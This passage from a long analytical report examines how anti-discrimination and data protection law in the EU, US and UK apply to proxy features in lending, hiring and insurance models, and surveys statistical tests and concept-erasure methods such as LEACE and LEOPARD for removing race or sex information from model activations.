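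A perfect match in the data may also mean little. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small number, and there is no obvious reason to think they would have been born elsewhere if their race had been different. Searching through combinations of fields makes chance matches more likely. Forty yes-or-no fields can form 9,880 sets of three, and even if none of these sets were linked to race, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of them.

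### What a claimant would have to show about the inside of a model

Testing whether a model uses a simple proxy is fairly easy. A claimant who can send applications to the model can change "wife" to "husband", leave everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. The evidence would be strongest if this change turned the claimant's own refusal into an approval.

Complex proxies are harder to test because the claimant must know what to change. Weerts and colleagues give the example of skin colour in a photograph, which depends on many pixels. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction, may show that the face matters, but not whether skin colour is the reason. To show that, the claimant would need pictures that differed only in skin colour. Similarly, subtle signs of sex in a CV's writing style are harder to remove than the word "women's".

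An internal feature could solve part of this problem. A direction that tracks race combines the postcode, school and phrasing that the model uses to estimate race, so an investigator can change the estimate without rewriting the application. This is roughly what Nguyen and Tan did with names. But the claimant would need access to the model's activations, which an interface that returns only a score does not provide.

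The feature would probably still fail the requirement of an inextricable link. Suppose that 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are Black, and that the model's race feature classifies 90% of each group correctly. It will mark 180 Black applicants and 80 others as Black. If the model lowers the scores of all 260, almost a third of the people it disadvantages are not Black, so the match with race is far from exact.

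A claimant could respond that the model disadvantaged all 260 people because it classified them as Black. The 80 others would then be like the white applicant with the African-sounding name in the British government's example of direct discrimination, where the employer's mistake did not matter. This argument avoids the need for an exact match, but it equates a number inside a model with an employer's belief. It falls under subjective discrimination, which has no accepted test for machines.

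### Objections to the requirement of an exact link

If the law requires a deterministic link between a proxy and a protected characteristic, it protects most strongly against the proxies that are easiest to recognise, such as pregnancy. Machine learning mostly produces imperfect proxies, whose use would usually fall under indirect discrimination, which the lender can try to justify.

Oddly, the requirement also means that a lender could improve its legal position by making a race feature slightly less accurate, even though this would help few Black applicants. In the example above, a feature with perfect accuracy would lower the scores of all 200 Black applicants, and the lender would have no defence. With 90% accuracy, it would lower the scores of 180 of them and 80 other people, and the lender may be able to justify it.

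Judges have a reason to keep the requirement strict. If any strong correlation were enough, much of what the law now treats as indirect discrimination would become direct, and firms would lose the chance to justify useful criteria. Under *CHEZ*, courts ask why a company adopted a practice, so they can treat the use of an imperfect proxy as direct discrimination without doing the same for every correlation. This test works well when a company has revealed its reasons, but less well when a training process chose the weights.

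Asking what would have happened "but for" a person's race also assumes that race can be separated from the rest of their life, which Hu and others dispute. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but use the method anyway, because courts routinely compare claimants with a hypothetical person who lacks the characteristic.

They also warn against using their framework to certify models, because a model that passes could still discriminate indirectly, or directly in a way the framework doesn't cover.

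### Insurance after *Test-Achats*

Insurance is one of the few areas with official guidance on which correlated factors a firm may still use once it is barred from using the protected characteristic itself. A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from setting premiums by sex, but let countries make an exception where statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception because it had no time limit. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums under new contracts, even though sex helps predict some claims.

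The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, issued in December 2011, allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". For example, a car insurer may charge more for a large engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. It may not base premiums on the driver's height or weight, presumably because these would mainly indicate the driver's sex.

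The guidance resembles Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account of proxies. On that account, engine size is acceptable if it still predicts claims among drivers of the same sex, and height is a proxy for sex if it does not.

The guidance is less helpful about how much weight a legitimate factor may have. Suppose each extra litre of engine size adds €50 to the expected cost of claims among drivers of the same sex. Men cost €60 more than women with the same engine, and each extra litre makes a driver 20 percentage points more likely to be a man. If the insurer fits a linear model without sex, omitted-variable bias raises the charge for each litre to

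*50 + 60 × 0.2 = €62*

Engine size is a true risk factor, but €12 of the charge reflects the driver's probable sex. An insurer that only checked its list of permitted factors would never notice this. A neural network might represent the risk and the driver's probable sex along different internal directions, in which case an engineer could in principle remove the second and keep the first. The guidelines predate such methods and do not cover whether an insurer should try this.

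### When an inference becomes sensitive data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories include health, religion, sexual orientation and data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". They don't include sex or age, so a lender that wants to train a probe for sex faces fewer obstacles than one that wants a probe for race.

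The prohibition can extend to data from which sensitive information can be inferred. In case C-184/20, a Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these names were sensitive data, because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company did not want to obtain it.

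If the lender runs a race probe on an applicant, the result is an estimate of that person's race and very probably sensitive data. The probe's direction is just a list of weights and doesn't describe any particular applicant. The activations that the model produces for each applicant are harder to classify when nobody runs a probe. They encode race in a form that the right tool could read, and after the Meta ruling, saying that it never wanted the information would not help the lender.

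A lending model calculates its activations from the application form, so they cannot reveal more about an applicant's race than a good enough analysis of the form would. If the activations are sensitive because someone could deduce race from them, the postcode and school on the form may be sensitive too, in which case almost every lender would be processing sensitive data about almost every customer. Judges may want to avoid that result, perhaps by distinguishing deductions an ordinary reader could make from those that require a specially trained classifier. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

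### The AI Act's duty to look for bias

A lender cannot easily find a race feature without information about race, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses this conflict. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A provider is broadly the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. The article covers data sets and does not mention internal features. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

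Article 10(5) originally also allowed these providers to process sensitive data when that was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The permission now also covers firms that deploy high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys its scoring model from another company can therefore use the permission too. Article 4a explicitly creates no duty for these additional firms to look for bias.

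Every firm that uses the permission must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions could make it harder to check whether a lender has removed a race feature. The lender could not share its race labels with an outside auditor if the auditor counts as another party. And a lender that deletes the labels after editing its model will have none left to check whether the feature has returned if it later retrains the model. It might keep the trained probe, since the article doesn't say whether probes must be deleted too, but using it on new applicants would generate new sensitive data.

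The Omnibus also postponed the duties in Article 10. For credit scoring and recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that introduced a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design would therefore avoid Article 10, but would still be subject to discrimination law.

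The digital rights network EDRi criticised the delays, and wrote in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus "weakens or complicates" safeguards, including those on sensitive data. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the wider permission to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported. The final text includes those words.

The AI Act does not apply in Britain as domestic law. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, and its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation when necessary to identify or keep under review whether groups have equality of opportunity or treatment. This exception does not cover decisions about particular individuals. A British lender could probably rely on it to test its model with race labels, but it is less clear that keeping equality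 "under review" includes training a probe in order to change the model.

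## Tests for when relying on a correlated feature is justified

A lender can lawfully use many features that disadvantage a protected group if it can justify them. American and European courts use different procedures to divide the burden of proof when judging that justification. Researchers have also devised statistical tests for whether relying on a feature is justified, and some of these try to separate the feature's information about default from its information about race.

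### The three American steps

Under Title VII, a worker must first prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

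In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court lightened the employer's burden. The case concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. The Court held that the company only had to produce evidence of a business reason, and that the workers had to prove the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that rule in 1991 but, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, kept the Court's requirement that workers identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity.

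That demand is hard to meet when the decisions come from many human managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let some 1.5 million women sue together, because the company had left decisions to individual managers and the women could not show that the managers used their discretion in a common way. Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) argues that a model removes this obstacle because it applies the same criteria to everyone and an investigator can rerun it with altered inputs. The judge in the Workday case called the company's screening system a "unified policy". Selmi (2022) also considers disparate-impact law adequate for reviewing algorithms, including opaque ones. Kim and Eisler say few cases have succeeded because rejected applicants rarely know which model assessed them and cannot see how it treated anyone else.

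Congress did not define business necessity. The Supreme Court considered what it requires in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which women challenged a prison system's minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system said that guards needed to be strong. The Court accepted that strength might be a legitimate requirement, but the prison system had no evidence linking its minimums to the strength the job required, and it could have tested strength directly. Requiring tall guards is surely rational if tall people tend to be stronger, so this case is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a rational business purpose is enough.

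Courts have sometimes accepted an alternative that does not exactly match the original practice. In *Murphy v. Derwinski* (1993), a hospital system for veterans required its Roman Catholic chaplains to be ordained priests, which excluded all women. An appeals court held that the Church's endorsement was enough. Only priests could give the sacraments, but most of a chaplain's work did not involve them, and the hospital could bring in a priest when a patient needed one. By the same reasoning, a lender might have to use a slightly less accurate model if it still predicts default well enough.

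The three steps still apply to private lawsuits over jobs, and courts use a similar sequence for housing and mortgages. The federal credit regulation no longer recognises claims based on effects, so for personal loans the steps matter mainly under state law. Employers' main official guidance on proving business necessity is a set of guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. These treat a selection procedure with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that test scores predict job performance. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review.

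### Proportionality in Europe

In Europe, a claimant must establish facts that suggest a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The firm must then show that the rule is proportionate. This means that the rule has a legitimate aim and is suitable for achieving it, that no available measure would achieve it with less harm, and that the harm to the group is not excessive compared with the benefit.

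The Court of Justice explained how these requirements would apply to the Bulgarian electricity meters if the national court found only indirect discrimination. Preventing tampering and recording consumption properly were legitimate aims, but the company would lose if it could have achieved them by less restrictive means. Even if it had no other means, it would lose if hanging the meters out of reach did excessive harm to residents' interest in checking their own consumption.

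A lender would therefore have a heavier burden in Europe than in the United States. In the United States, the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative, while in Europe the lender has to show that none was available. The American test also has no separate step for weighing the harm against the benefit. Suppose a feature makes a lender's predictions very slightly more accurate but halves the approval rate for Black applicants, and no other feature would improve accuracy as much. An American court could accept the feature as necessary, but a European court might find the harm out of proportion to the gain.

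EU law applies the proportionality test to race and sex both at work and in the supply of goods and services, including loans. It applies the test to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work, although member states may go further. Britain's Equality Act applies the test to most protected characteristics in both settings.

Neither procedure gives a lender a formula for deciding which features to keep. In *Dothard*, the Supreme Court did not say how closely height had to correlate with strength, and a European court has no fixed scale for comparing accuracy with harm.

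### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, turn the reasoning of *Dothard* into a statistical procedure, the input accountability test. The prison system would take its existing guards, whose strength it can measure, and fit the equation

*Height = α × Strength + ε*

where α is a constant and ε is the part of a guard's height that strength does not account for. Height passes the test if ε is unrelated to sex. If women tend to be shorter than equally strong men, height fails, and the prison system must stop using it.

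The researchers give the example of twelve imaginary applicants for a job that requires a strength of 60 out of 100. The six men have strengths of 100, 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40, and the six women have strengths of 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10. All the men meet the height requirement and none of the women do. Height is therefore correlated with strength, but the requirement excludes two women who are strong enough and admits two men who are not, so all its mistakes favour men.

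A muscle-mass measurement also makes four mistakes, but they are split evenly between men and women. It excludes one strong man and one strong woman, and admits one weak man and one weak woman. Men pass the height requirement about 31 percentage points more often than a straight line fitted to these twelve people predicts from their strength, and women pass about 31 points less often. With muscle mass, the differences shrink to about 2.5 points. Muscle mass passes the test even though it admits four men and only two women, because four of the men and two of the women are strong enough for the job.

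Bartlett and colleagues contrast their input accountability test with a 2019 proposal by the US housing department, which would have protected a lender whose model was "predictive of risk" if its inputs were not substitutes for a protected characteristic. They argue that this rule might have allowed even explicit redlining if borrowers in mainly minority districts were, on average, slightly riskier. Their test would require a lender to check whether minority borrowers were more likely to live in those districts than equally creditworthy White borrowers.

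The test doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. Suppose the prison system replaces the height rule with a strength exam and demands a score of 80, though the job requires only 60. The exam passes the test because it measures strength without error, but three men and no women get the job, even though two of the women are strong enough. Bartlett and colleagues therefore treat the search for a less discriminatory alternative mainly as a question of whether the cut-off is higher than the job requires.

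A lender would also have to decide how strong the link between ε and the protected group must be before a feature fails. Courts often use a 5% significance level, but with millions of records almost any difference is statistically significant. A feature could therefore fail at a large bank because of a trivial link that a small lender would never detect.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Causal tests trace how a protected characteristic affects a decision. A woman may score lower than a man because she has fewer years of experience, or because the model reacts to her first name. An auditor decides which of these causal paths are acceptable and estimates how much of the gap each one explains.

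Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply this method to language models that score résumés. They treat education and years of experience as legitimate qualifications, and names and home states as demographic proxies. With men's average score minus women's as the total effect, they divide it as follows:

*total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies*

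The estimated direct effect is how much the score would change if a woman became a man while her education, experience, name and state stayed the same. The qualifications and the proxies are then changed in turn. The effect of changing one may depend on whether the other has already changed, so the results are averaged over both orders.

This method needs data in which people's characteristics are correlated as they are in real life. Real résumé collections usually omit race and sex, and many earlier studies attached invented names to existing résumés, which breaks any link between sex and, say, experience. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population surveys and name records. They had language models, including some that can read images, score each résumé's suitability for a job from 0 to 100. Some versions included an artificial photograph.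 The five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected characteristics (sex and race) and four models for each combination gave 120 cases.

In 53 of the 120 cases, significant effects ran through both qualifications and proxies. In six cases, the disparity ran only through qualifications, which an employer might be able to justify. In another six, it ran only through proxies, which the researchers regard as unlawful. There were also six cases in which the direct effect and the combined effect through qualifications and proxies roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have found no problem.

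Of the 80 cases without photographs, 49 showed a significant direct effect even though the résumés did not state anyone's race or sex. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred race or sex and used it. But a model that reads only a résumé can react to a candidate's sex only through something on the page, and if it infers sex from a name, the effect should count as running through a proxy. The researchers also had to group names and other detailed categories to get stable estimates, so some of the reported direct effect may come from details lost in the grouping. The photographs are better evidence because they were on neither list. Adding one noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

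The results also depend on how the auditor sorts the fields. An employer might say it considers a candidate's state because relocation is expensive, and a claimant might say a degree requirement is unnecessary for the job. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are only one reasonable choice and that another country or industry might need different ones. Their method measures the effects along each path, but someone still has to decide which paths are legitimate.

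### Averaging the characteristic out

In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed correcting a model's weights instead of banning its inputs. A lender using this method fits the model with the protected characteristic included, then assigns every applicant the same average value for that characteristic. Mathias Lindholm and co-authors later developed a version for insurance prices.

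Take the loan officers' formula again, with *x* for years in a job and *s* equal to 1 for Black applicants:

*y = 2x − 10s*

If 30% of applicants are Black, the average value of *s* is 0.3, and the corrected score is

*2x − 10 × 0.3 = 2x − 3*

Omitted-variable bias would have raised the weight on *x* to 3 in a model fitted without race. If applicants have spent an average of five years in their jobs, that model's formula is 3*x* − 8. It gives an applicant with two years −2 instead of the corrected model's 1, and an applicant with eight years 16 instead of 13.

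For models that are not simple sums, the lender calculates a prediction for each possible value of the characteristic and averages them:

*h(x) = Σ p(s) × f(x, s)*

Here *f* is the model fitted with the characteristic, and *p(s)* is the share of people with value *s*. The shares must be the same for every applicant, because using the probability that a particular applicant is Black, given the rest of the form, would bring back the inference the lender was trying to remove.

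The lender needs to know or estimate applicants' race to fit the model, but not to score a new applicant. This is awkward for a lender in the EU, where the GDPR has special rules for data on race. In the United States, a lender also has to consider disparate treatment. Bartlett and colleagues say that a model that scores men and women differently would be unlawful, and that proponents of averaging assign everyone the same value to avoid this.

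They also object on practical grounds that averaging makes predictions less accurate, especially in common machine-learning models, and that the errors may themselves disadvantage qualified members of a protected group. In a simple example, they found that averaging hardly changed the bias in the final decisions. This can happen when the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. In the loan example, both 3*x* − 8 and 2*x* − 3 rise with *x*, so they rank applicants in the same order, and a lender that approves the top hundred will approve the same people with either formula. The correction affects the ranking only when the model has other features, since *x* then counts for less relative to them. It matters more for insurance premiums or interest rates, because what customers pay depends on the score itself.

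### When the target is biased

All of these methods depend on data about past decisions or outcomes, which may not measure what the firm cares about. Bartlett and colleagues describe an algorithm from the health insurer UnitedHealth that was meant to tell hospitals which patients were sickest but used the cost of care as its measure of illness. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

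With a biased target, the input accountability test can reject a good feature and accept a bad one. Suppose a lender treats the loan officers' scores as its measure of creditworthiness, although in truth only years in a job matter. Rearranging their formula gives

*x = y/2 + 5s*

so among applicants with the same score, Black applicants have spent five more years in their jobs than White ones. The remainder tracks race, and *x* fails the test. By contrast, a field that recorded the officers' overall opinion of each applicant would match the scores perfectly and pass.

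Bartlett and colleagues recognise that a mismeasured target can invalidate their test, and they recommend repeating it with other measures. Researchers found this problem in UnitedHealth's algorithm by using data on actual illness. Lenders have a further difficulty because they observe defaults only among people who received loans. Bartlett and colleagues imagine a loan officer who approves applicants in low-paid occupations only if they dress well, which in this example predicts repayment. A model with data on the borrowers' occupations but not their clothes will underestimate the risk of lending to people in those occupations. Data on borrowers' cash flow might reveal the mistake.

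The causal method in *PopResume* does not use a target. It measures how a model's scores respond to experience, but not whether experience improves job performance. If an employer gave too much credit for unbroken careers in its old ratings, a model trained on those ratings would favour men through the experience path, and an auditor using this method would record the effect as legitimate.

Averaging works well if the bias is a fixed penalty, as in the loan officers' scores. Including race in the fitted model separates the penalty from the value of experience, and averaging then spreads the penalty over everyone. Averaging would work less well if the officers had undervalued years spent in care work, and more Black applicants than White ones had worked in care. The fitted model would attribute the lower scores to care work, not to race, so averaging wouldn't correct them.

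The method also cannot distinguish a biased penalty from a real difference in default rates. If Black borrowers defaulted more often because they had less savings, and the lender did not record savings, the fitted model would contain a similar term for race. Averaging would remove that term too. The law might require this, but the lender would then overestimate some borrowers' chances of repaying and underestimate others'.

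### When a feature is partly legitimate and partly a proxy

Under the input accountability test, a lender must keep or drop a whole feature. Postcode might indicate both race and local unemployment, which affects repayment. If equally creditworthy borrowers of different races tend to live in different postcodes, postcode fails the test and the lender also loses the information about unemployment. Bartlett and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that American law has long allowed some loss of accuracy, and that a ban encourages firms to look for better measures, such as unemployment itself.

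Causal tests can err in the opposite direction. An auditor who lists years in a job as a permitted feature will treat its whole effect as legitimate. In the lending example, the blind model gives *x* a weight of 3, of which 1 comes from the correlation between *x* and race, but a path-based audit would accept the full weight.

The same problem affects the exempt variables that Yeom and colleagues added to their method for finding proxies in linear models. If an investigator decides that business necessity justifies an input, the algorithm can ignore proxies based on that input and search for others. The researchers tried this on two sets of policing data. In one, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest overall, which suggests that a single input was responsible for much of the proxy use. A court could use a result like this to decide which input to examine, but a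 firm could hide a good deal of proxy use inside an input that it had persuaded the court to exempt.

Averaging handles mixed features best, because it can keep part of a feature's weight. In the lending example, it keeps 2 of the 3 points and removes the other. It would also have lowered the car insurer's charge for engine size from €62 per litre to €50, the amount that reflects a true risk factor. But this division of the weight is only as accurate as the data on the protected characteristic. If a lender guesses applicants' race from their names and often guesses wrong, some of the racial penalty will end up in the weights on other features.

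In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) describes a bank whose model finds that divorced people default more often. The bank is not allowed to refuse loans because of marital status, but it can observe whether someone has changed surname and how many joint accounts they have. These two facts predict default only through their link to divorce. If the bank included marital status when fitting its model, the surname and account variables would each get a weight of zero, and averaging would remove the effect of divorce completely.

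Fagan's own solution is to compare decision tools and prefer the one whose features have the least total power as proxies. Lawmakers could later cap that power as they learned what was achievable. The comparison resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, and it avoids having to label each feature legitimate or not. But the best of several tools may still rely heavily on proxies, and a tool with little proxy power may be of little use to the bank.

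### Firms that cannot explain their models

A lender may be unable to say whether its model relies on legitimate information or on race. In *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) argue that the lender should then lose. They present the argument as a court judgment from an imaginary state populated by animals, whose police department hires recruits with a model trained on its personnel files. The department has removed species from the files, but the model still favours carnivores over herbivores. Everyone accepts that its target, an index of job performance, is fair. Four officers represent the data:

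| Officer | Diet | Job performance | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The score predicts performance. Officers who score 100 perform at 100 on average, and those who score 150 perform at 150 on average. But the score only shows whether an officer is a carnivore. If the department hires everyone who scores at least 120, it takes Bert and rejects Charles, who is better at the job.

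The lower courts in the story rule for the department because its model is accurate and the herbivores have not proposed a better one. Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional court reverses the decision. It holds that once claimants have shown a disparate impact, the employer must explain why the model predicts performance, not just show that it does. Running speed is easy to explain because officers have to chase suspects, but the department could justify using a preference for a particular pop song only if it could show, for instance, that fast music motivates officers to exercise. As precedent, Grimmelmann and Westreich cite a US banking regulator's 1997 statement that it would accept a variable in a credit-scoring model if it was statistically related to repayment and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

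One proposal puts the burden of explaining a model on the employer because it has the data and chose to use the model. The rule does not depend on what the employer knows, so a firm gains nothing by not examining its model closely. An employer may keep its methods secret, but it cannot then use the model's accuracy as a defence. Firms whose models have no disparate impact do not have to explain anything.

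The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose work prompted the story, think existing American law would favour the police department. They regard accuracy as enough to establish business necessity, and they expect courts, following *Ricci*, to rule that rebalancing the results is disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel's presumption in favour of selection procedures would further strengthen the department's position. Kim and Eisler, whose view is closer to Grimmelmann and Westreich's, expect a company that cannot interpret its model to struggle to prove business necessity, which would give it a reason to build one it can interpret.

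One might object that employers have never had to explain human judgment in this way. Managers often cannot say why they preferred one candidate, and the reasons they give may be wrong. Grimmelmann and Westreich reply that an employer can at least question the people who designed a traditional procedure. A more serious problem is that explanations are easy to invent, and a lender with a thousand features could probably find a plausible one for most of them, including those that mainly reveal race. Grimmelmann and Westreich want evidence for each causal link, but gathering it for a thousand features would be very expensive, and a small lender might have to give up even a fair model.

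In the police example, the department could discover the problem without a causal explanation by checking whether scores predict performance among carnivores alone and among herbivores alone. They don't, so the score fails the statistical test of a proxy. Real cases will rarely be this clear, because a model that partly relies on race will usually still predict something within each group.

European courts have already moved some way towards Grimmelmann and Westreich's position. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's system of pay supplements was so opaque that workers could not tell how it had set their wages. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. In *Essop*, older and ethnic minority candidates failed a promotion exam more often, for reasons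 nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that they did not have to explain the difference to claim indirect discrimination, though the employer could still try to justify the exam.

A lender that uses a neural network could try to meet such a burden by showing that changing the network's race feature does not change its lending decisions, but this would be weak evidence.

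## How a feature inside a model is found and removed

A lender usually finds the race feature in its model by running the model on applicants whose race it knows or has estimated, and comparing the groups' activations. It can then attempt concept erasure, which means editing the activations so that probes of a specified kind can no longer predict race from them. Some methods block only the simplest probes and leave most other information intact. Others try to block every probe, and usually damage more of the information the model needs.

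### Making the groups' averages equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, fail if and only if every group has the same average activations. Any weighted sum then has the same average for every group, and the probe does best by making the same guess for everyone.

Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible:

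*r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)*

Here *x* is the list of activations for one applicant, *μ* is the average list for all applicants, and *r(x)* is the edited list. The matrix *W* rescales and combines the activations so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The matrix *P* then keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and *W⁺* reverses the transformation made by *W*. The formula subtracts the part of an applicant's difference from the average that is associated with race.

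Suppose the network holds only two activations for each applicant, *h₁* and *h₂*, and half the applicants are Black and half are White. On average, *h₁* is 6 for Black applicants and 2 for White applicants, while *h₂* is 5 for both. The groups have the same spread around their averages, and the overall average *μ* is (4, 5). If *h₁* and *h₂* are uncorrelated, *P* keeps only *h₁*, and the formula subtracts the whole difference between each applicant's *h₁* and 4. A Black applicant at (7, 9) and a White applicant at (3, 9) both move to (4, 9).

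Suppose that within each group, *h₁* rises by half a point on average for each extra point of *h₂*. LEACE then sets *h₁* to 4 + 0.5 × (*h₂* − 5), the value predicted from *h₂* alone, and both applicants move to (6, 9). This keeps the information that the two activations share, so the edits are smaller on average. In either case, both groups end up with an average of (4, 5), so a linear probe can't tell them apart.

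Removing one direction matters less in a real network, which has far more than two. With two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction, and with five groups it removes at most four. An older method trains a probe, deletes the direction the probe found, and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues tried to hide 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360 and still did not hide them completely.

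Even for weighted sums, the guarantee covers only the measures of error that probes normally minimise in training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can have the same average for two groups and still tend to rank members of one above members of the other. For example, a sum might give every White applicant 0, nine in ten Black applicants 1, and the tenth −9. Both groups average 0, but the sum ranks a random Black applicant above a random White one 90% of the time. A lender also has to estimate *μ*, *W* and *P* from a sample, so the groups' averages will match only approximately for new applicants.

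LEACE cannot distinguish race from a qualification associated with race. If *h₂* recorded gaps in job history and averaged 6 for Black applicants and 4 for White ones, LEACE would equalise those averages too. Any linear model that used the edited activations would then give both groups the same average score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, a later variant that equalises the averages but preserves the covariance between the activations and whatever the model is meant to predict, such as default.

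Researchers usually test erasure on a set of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions and as male or female. BERT, an older language model, converts each biography into 768 numbers. The researchers remove gender from these numbers and check how well a classifier can still predict profession. After erasure with LEACE, linear probes predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

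The edit also made the profession classifier treat men and women more alike. The difference between the sexes in the chance of having their profession correctly identified, in a kind of average across the professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited numbers. LEACE makes the average numbers for all women and all men equal, but differences can remain between, say, female and male surgeons.

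BERT's output is a single list of numbers, but a lender's network has many layers. Belrose and colleagues extended LEACE to whole networks with a procedure called concept scrubbing, which edits the first layer's activations, passes them to the second layer, works out a new edit there, and repeats this through the last layer. They tested it on parts of speech, not on race or sex. In the language model LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This difference shows that the model was using part-of-speech information, and a lender could run the same check for race.

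### Differences that averages hide

Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. If an activation is 0 for every White applicant, −2 for half of the Black applicants and 2 for the other half, the averages match, but a probe that squares the number identifies everyone correctly. A neural network can compute something close to a square, so the later layers of a lender's model could also tell the groups apart. Nonlinear erasure tries to remove these patterns too.

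One approach is to make the groups' entire distributions match, as Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do with a method called LEOPARD. It keeps a chosen number of dimensions, discards the rest, and searches for the dimensions in which the groups look most alike. The quantity it minimises is called the maximum mean discrepancy. For groups *A* and *B*, its square is

*average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)*

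where *a* and *a′* are different members of *A*, *b* and *b′* are different members of *B*, and *k* is a similarity score that is highest for identical lists of activations and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the result is zero. The best version of LEOPARD applies a form of LEACE first, because the search alone does not reliably equalise the averages.

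LEOPARD's user decides how many dimensions to keep. On the biographies, a nonlinear probe initially predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, this fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%, a slight further drop for gender but a larger one for profession.

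*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a method, Obliviator, that instead minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between functions of the activations and functions of the gender label. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the activations and gender are statistically independent. In each round, a small network transforms the activations to reduce their dependence on gender while keeping their dependence on the original data. A second step then rearranges the result so that the useful information is easier to preserve in the next round. If profession labels are available, Obliviator can use them to protect information about profession specifically.

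An October 2026 method from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The encoder *e* turns the activations *x* into a new list, and the decoder *d* tries to rebuild *x* from that list and the gender label *c*. Training minimises

*average ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)*

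where λ sets how heavily to penalise dependence on gender. Since the decoder receives the gender label separately, the new list does not need to contain it, but it does need everything else in *x*. The model that predicts professions then uses only the new list.

The table compares results on BERT's version of the biographies. The figures for unedited activations and LEOPARD come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest come from Simai and colleagues. The probes may differ somewhat between the two papers.

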